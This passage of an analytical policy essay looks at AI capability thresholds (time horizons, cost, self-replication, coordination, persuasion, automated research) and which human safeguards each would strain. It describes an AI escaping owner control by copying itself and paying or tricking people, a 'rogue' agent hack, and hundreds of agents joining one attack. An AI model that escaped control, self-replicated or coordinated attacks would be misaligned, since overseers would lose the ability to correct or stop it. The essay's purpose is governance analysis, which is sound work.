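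The figure of 80 came from OpenAI itself. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports Bonta's complaint that the company had not provided detailed information on dozens of other incidents. The best argument for compulsory audits is that liability is a weak threat if the defendant holds most of the evidence. Regulators can test a car without visiting the factory, but they can't afford to rebuild a leading AI model, as Hadfield and Koh point out, so they need access to the developer's data and methods. An audit law could compel that access, but the company wouldn't have to fix what the auditors found unless the law also gave someone the power to order repairs. Companies that choose and pay their own auditors will tend to prefer lenient ones. A state could discourage this by keeping a register of approved auditors and removing those who miss obvious faults.

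A voluntary agreement, such as the White House accord with AI companies, can't compel access or repairs, but it may indirectly gain some legal force. California's case includes the claim that OpenAI's public statements about safety were deceptive. If that claim succeeds, a company that advertises a voluntary promise and then breaks it could face the same charge. The risk is that companies will respond by promising less.

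## Which capability thresholds strain which safeguards

Each safeguard fails at a capability threshold, a level of AI ability at which an assumption behind the safeguard stops holding. A lawsuit can restrain an agent whose owner has money and can be found, but not an agent that pays its own bills from an untraceable account. A strike can hurt a company only while its agents still need human colleagues. People who know which thresholds are close can decide which safeguards to repair first.

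Seven thresholds seem most important:

1. Reliable work over days. Supervisors assume that an agent will come back to a person before it has gone far. An agent that can work correctly for a week could choose a supplier, sign a contract and pay before anyone looks.
2. Lower cost than people across most tasks. Workers and taxpayers have leverage only while it is expensive to do without them.
3. Obtaining resources and running without human staff. Courts, tax offices and off switches assume that some person owns, pays for and maintains every machine.
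4. Coordination among many agents. Auditors assume that agents act separately, so that one agent can expose another's fault.
5. Persuasion beyond experts. Elections assume that nobody can shift millions of voters at will, and supervision assumes that reviewers can resist an agent's arguments.
6. Administering and policing without human staff. Constitutions depend partly on officials and soldiers who might refuse an order.
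7. Automated AI research. Plans to repair any of these safeguards assume that AI improves slowly enough for people to finish the repairs.

### Time horizons

Researchers often describe how demanding a task an agent can do by its time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defined this as the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Professionals attempt more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It then has a model try each task six times and fits a curve to the results, which amounts to:

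chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time people need to complete a task, h is the model's 50% horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent runs. When agents succeed, they usually finish much faster than people.

Horizons shrink quickly as the required success rate rises. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Extrapolating from these values with the formula gives a 95% horizon of about two minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks would distort the result.

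Reliability matters more when people delegate a job than when they ask for help with it. Suppose an employee's time on a job costs $200, an AI attempt costs $10, and her time checking it costs $20. If half the attempts fail and she redoes those jobs, the average cost is $130, so the model is still a useful tool. But if nobody checks the work and each failure costs the company $5,000, the agent must fail less than 3.8% of the time to be cheaper than the employee. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus makes a similar objection to alarm about METR's chart, which he says doesn't address reliable performance.

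An average success rate can hide tasks that an agent already does reliably. METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who learns which tasks it always gets right can hand those over immediately. Workers may lose leverage one task at a time, long before any model's 95% horizon reaches a working day.

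METR's original tests can't measure the newest models precisely, because METR can only estimate a model's time horizon well if the model fails enough of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on those tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about that level in May 2026. The tasks leave more room to measure horizons at 80% success, where Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the same model's horizon at 4 hours.

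METR's researchers responded with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports the results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish now doubles about every 3.6 months. The original study found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, though possibly a shorter one since 2024. Starting from 40 hours, task length would reach about 130 hours after a year at the seven-month rate, or 400 at the 3.6-month rate. Both projections assume that the trend continues, and the figures for Astra are second-hand.

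### How test tasks differ from jobs

An agent with a horizon of a week can't necessarily replace an employee for a week. METR's tasks are self-contained, a computer scores them, and the people it times on them are more like new hires than experienced staff. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph*, and METR acknowledges, that the tasks involve no other agents and seldom involve scarce resources or penalties for mistakes. The window company's purchasing agent would face all three, because it bargains with suppliers' agents, works within a budget and can stop the factory by ordering the wrong alloy.

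The gap also varies between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and general computer use. METR found similar exponential growth there but very different time horizons, and expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

Models do worst where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models partly by rewarding success, which is easier when a computer can recognise a right answer. People may therefore keep their leverage longest in work that needs judgment, such as choosing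 what a company should make or which research to pursue.

Naam compares the benchmarks with records of real work inside AI companies. He estimates that agents can do tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure. Part of this gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to the task, while an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. If experts were ten times as fast, the remaining gap would be only about threefold. Naam's comparison is still good evidence that a benchmark horizon doesn't translate directly into hours of someone's job.

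### AI research inside AI companies

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warned that some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

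Results also varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication tasks and 43% for building research infrastructure. It also notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of time to correct.

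People still supply most of the ideas. Infobae reports that the researchers who handled the first stage of training for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, said people had come up with every central idea. By the time of GPT-6.2 Astra in November, some said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. One said that the main idea had been their own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Another had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

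METR estimates that Anthropic's models now improve 1.9 times as fast as before, but considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. METR warns that its measure covers easily checked tasks, which may exaggerate the real improvement. In informal polls, employees guessed that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treats those answers as very weak evidence.

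Even if the employees are right about some of their work, the company's overall progress could be much slower. Suppose AI makes half of a researcher's work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged. A project that took her 40 hours now takes about 22, so she is only about 1.8 times as fast overall. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes this problem at OpenAI, where hard-to-automate work could limit progress as it takes up more of researchers' time. The shortage of computing power could also limit progress. But each remaining task that AI learns to do would reduce the limit set by unautomated work.

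AI researchers have leverage over their employers because they can resign, refuse a project or warn the public, but agents may already be reducing that leverage. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. In another poll, 27 of 28 said they would rather work with the latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. These polls come close to measuring researchers' leverage, though the choices were hypothetical and people might choose differently if colleagues were really about to leave. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that one team had closed the sessions where human staff helped researchers with technical problems.

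### Cost, copying and control

METR has proposed measuring the cost threshold with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement for the same money. The agent is cheaper only below that budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that people spent about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models, with up to $10,000 to spend per run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The best model, Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster.

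The measure includes the cost of the experiments as well as the cost of the worker, while a comparison of hourly rates would leave out the experiments. But it covers only one contest, which people had already optimised 82 times. The result might be very different for checking invoices, and most occupations have no comparable figure.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has studied whether AI could copy itself and keep running. Its *RepliBench* (2025) divided the problem into 20 groups of tasks and tested five models. In 15 groups, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. AISI concluded that none of the five yet posed a credible threat of self-replication. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), AISI reported success rates above 60% on self-replication tests for two newer models, compared with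 about 5% for the best models of 2023. It still considered a real attempt unlikely to succeed. Companies have released several generations of models since then.

An AI that could copy itself would still need people to run power stations, replace broken chips and repair cables. It might pay people to do this work or trick them into it, so it could escape its owner's control while human workers as a whole could still, in principle, stop it. To be fully independent, it would need machines that could do all of that physical work.

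Evidence on the remaining thresholds is patchier. The attack on Hugging Face showed that hundreds of agents can work together without permission, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than elite debaters. No widely used benchmark tests whether AI could run a tax office or a police force. Success at paperwork would be weak evidence that AI could replace police, because a government would also need machines that could search buildings and make arrests.

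### The thresholds compared

| Threshold | Safeguards under most strain | Best available measure | Latest value | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable work over days | Approval of each act; workers' leverage | Time horizon | About a working week at 50% success, reported second-hand; 4 hours at 80% for an earlier model | Messy work, colleagues and costly mistakes |
| Lower cost than people | Strikes, taxes on wages and consumer spending | Expenditure horizon | $0 to $3,300 in one research contest | Nearly every other occupation |
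| Running without human staff | Off switches, lawsuits, taxes and ownership | Self-replication tests | Over 60% success for two models in 2025 | Opposition from people, and dependence on power and repairs |
| Coordination among agents | Audits and independent checks | Incidents and small experiments | About 700 of 1,200 agents joined one attack | How often agents cooperate in ordinary work |
| Persuasion beyond experts | Elections and human review | Experiments against skilled people | 4.6 points more than elite debaters | Repeated contact, rival campaigns and actual votes |
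| Governing without human staff | Refusal of orders; citizens' consent | None in wide use | Unknown | Whether people could still refuse to take part |
| Automated AI research | Time to repair other safeguards; researchers' leverage | Success on companies' own tasks; pace of improvement | 35% on tasks of four to eight hours at OpenAI; 1.9 times the earlier pace at Anthropic | Who chooses the research, and what AI did to earlier results |

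An AI that could obtain resources and run without human staff would break the most assumptions behind existing safeguards. No identifiable person would answer for it, it would not need human workers, it could spend money for its own ends, and people might be unable to stop it. AI that works reliably for days mainly weakens the assumptions that a person starts each action and that people can keep up. Cheap AI labour directly removes only one assumption, that human work is needed, but its effect could be larger than that count suggests because strikes, wage taxes, consumers' influence and officials' power to refuse orders all depend on that need.

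Persuasion directly affects fewer safeguards, but they include elections and human review, which people would need in order to restore the others. Automated research threatens safeguards mostly because it could help AI reach all the other thresholds sooner.

The thresholds also differ in how much warning they would give. Payroll records can show a fall in hiring within months, though economists still disagree about whether AI caused the recent fall in hiring of young workers. Benchmarks give some warning about long tasks until models become too capable for them to measure. The best evidence on automated research is in companies' private data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated how much development was accelerating. A government planning to replace its police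 would have an even stronger reason than a company to keep its progress secret.

A company that regrets replacing its staff can hire people again if workers still have the skills. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills once they anticipate automation, so the skills may start to disappear before agents do the work. Voters can correct a mistake at the next election if the government holds one. The spread of an AI with its own money and servers would be much harder to reverse, since it would have no owner to sue and no staff who could walk out. A government with an automated police force could use it against people who wanted human officers back.

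### Whether ordinary substitution comes first

Independence from human staff looks like the most dangerous threshold because it would strain so many safeguards and be so hard to undo, but cheap AI labour may matter more in the next few years. Workers lose leverage when an agent can do their job reliably at nearly the same cost, even if it is unreliable at other work and can't copy itself, deceive anyone or invent a better AI. This can happen while the agent's owner remains fully in control and every purchase is legal.

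Full independence from people would probably also have to come later. If power stations, chip factories and repair firms still need people, an AI can't last long without human staff. Machines would first have to become good enough to replace those people, and by then many other workers would have lost their leverage too. An AI could escape onto rented computers earlier and cause serious harm, but the people who control electricity and equipment would still have some leverage against it.

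Automated research is different because it doesn't depend on the rest of the economy adopting AI. Suppose a legislature needs six years to replace taxes on wages and protect people's new income. If agents would take over most office work in eight years without any speedup from automated research, the legislature has two years to spare. If everything needed for that takeover happened 1.9 times as fast, it would take about four years, and the legislature would be nearly two years late. Automated research could therefore turn a manageable loss of leverage into one that people cannot repair in time.

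That example assumes that if models improve faster, offices will change equally fast. METR did not measure this, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Cheap substitution is still more likely to strain safeguards first, because it requires fewer new abilities and employers already have a reason to pursue it. How quickly research accelerates will affect how long people have to respond.

### When capability does not become power

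The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a capable system isn't necessarily a powerful one. Companies have to reorganise their work around a new technology, as factories did around electric motors, and this can take decades. Laws and safety requirements slow its use where mistakes are dangerous. People can also keep power from a capable AI by limiting what it can access and is allowed to do. On this view, even an agent that is perfect at buying aluminium has no economic power until a company gives it a budget.

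Surveys from 2025 fit this account. In the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 23% of respondents said their organisations were expanding the use of AI agents somewhere in the business, but no more than 10% said so for any particular function, such as finance. Both surveys are over a year old, so they can't show how firms have responded to the latest agents. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, published in Faster, Please! after Claude Mythos Preview's record in May, argued that such results alone wouldn't persuade American companies to hand over control.

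Delegation inside AI companies has been much faster. By October 2026, OpenAI's researchers were each running the equivalent of 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae. The median researcher's use would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices, up from $1,500 in September. These employees have unusually good access to the models, know how to use them and work mainly with software, so they face few of the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Their use is therefore a poor guide to how quickly hospitals or window companies will adopt agents. But AI companies can automate research by changing only their own habits, so slow adoption elsewhere would do little to delay it.

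Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest point is that people choose how much authority to give an agent. This partly supports explicit safeguards such as permissions, laws and human supervision, but it isn't evidence that those safeguards will last. A factory may take ten years to adopt agents, and its workers may still have no leverage at the end. The delay would help them only if they used it to secure votes, ownership or legal protection.

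AI's current weakness on open-ended work also supports their view. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor welcomed METR's more creative tests and was not surprised by the models' poor results. But a company can profit from replacing routine workers while still relying on people for judgment. The few who exercise that judgment might gain leverage, while the many who lose routine jobs could have less.

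### What companies' thresholds leave out

AI companies already use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safety measures. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. The revision stopped tracking persuasion and left it to the company's other policies. Google DeepMind's framework covers similar dangers and, since September 2025, harmful manipulation. This addition comes closer to protecting elections, but it addresses misuse severe enough to cause large-scale harm, not a gradual loss of voters' influence.

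Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the point at which AI would compress two years of progress into one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. Anthropic said in August that it did not believe it had crossed the threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR said after METR's investigation that the company appeared to have crossed it already. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish promising a separate company report on where it stands.

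These thresholds mostly cover catastrophic harm and automated research. A model could stay below all of them while making most office workers easy to replace. One reason is that a developer can test a model's knowledge of weapons before release, whereas the model's effect on workers depends on prices, laws and thousands of other companies. The developer's profits may also depend on customers replacing staff, so it has little reason to limit that effect.

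Kulveit and colleagues propose measures that governments or researchers could use instead. Economic measures would track the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and how wealth shifts between industries that rely on AI and those that rely on people. The window company could report what share of its purchases an agent completed alone. Political measures would track how complex laws have become, how large a role AI plays in courts, policy and security forces, and whether democratic procedures still change what governments do. Cultural measures would track what share of widely read or watched material is still created by people, and how strongly people become attached to AI systems.

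Such measures would need careful definitions. If a manager approves an agent's choice of supplier in three seconds, a company could count that as a human decision, even if the manager had no time to consider it. An auditor would learn more by checking how often managers reject recommendations and what happens when they do. Companies hold most of these records, so governments would probably have to require disclosure.

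Kulveit and colleagues also want indicators of how losses in one area spread to another. If AI companies gained a larger share of income, researchers could check whether their lobbying increased and whether new laws then helped them gain still more. Researchers would also need to distinguish AI that helps people do more from AI that replaces their influence. Sales figures don't show the difference, because both may make a company more productive.

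The hardest task is deciding what level should cause alarm. Kulveit and colleagues treat the tipping points beyond which human influence is critically compromised as an open research question. A government could start by estimating how much of each essential service would continue if all its human staff stayed home for a week. If that share rose from a tenth to nine tenths for the police or the tax office, the staff would have lost most of their power to refuse, even if nobody had yet lost a job.
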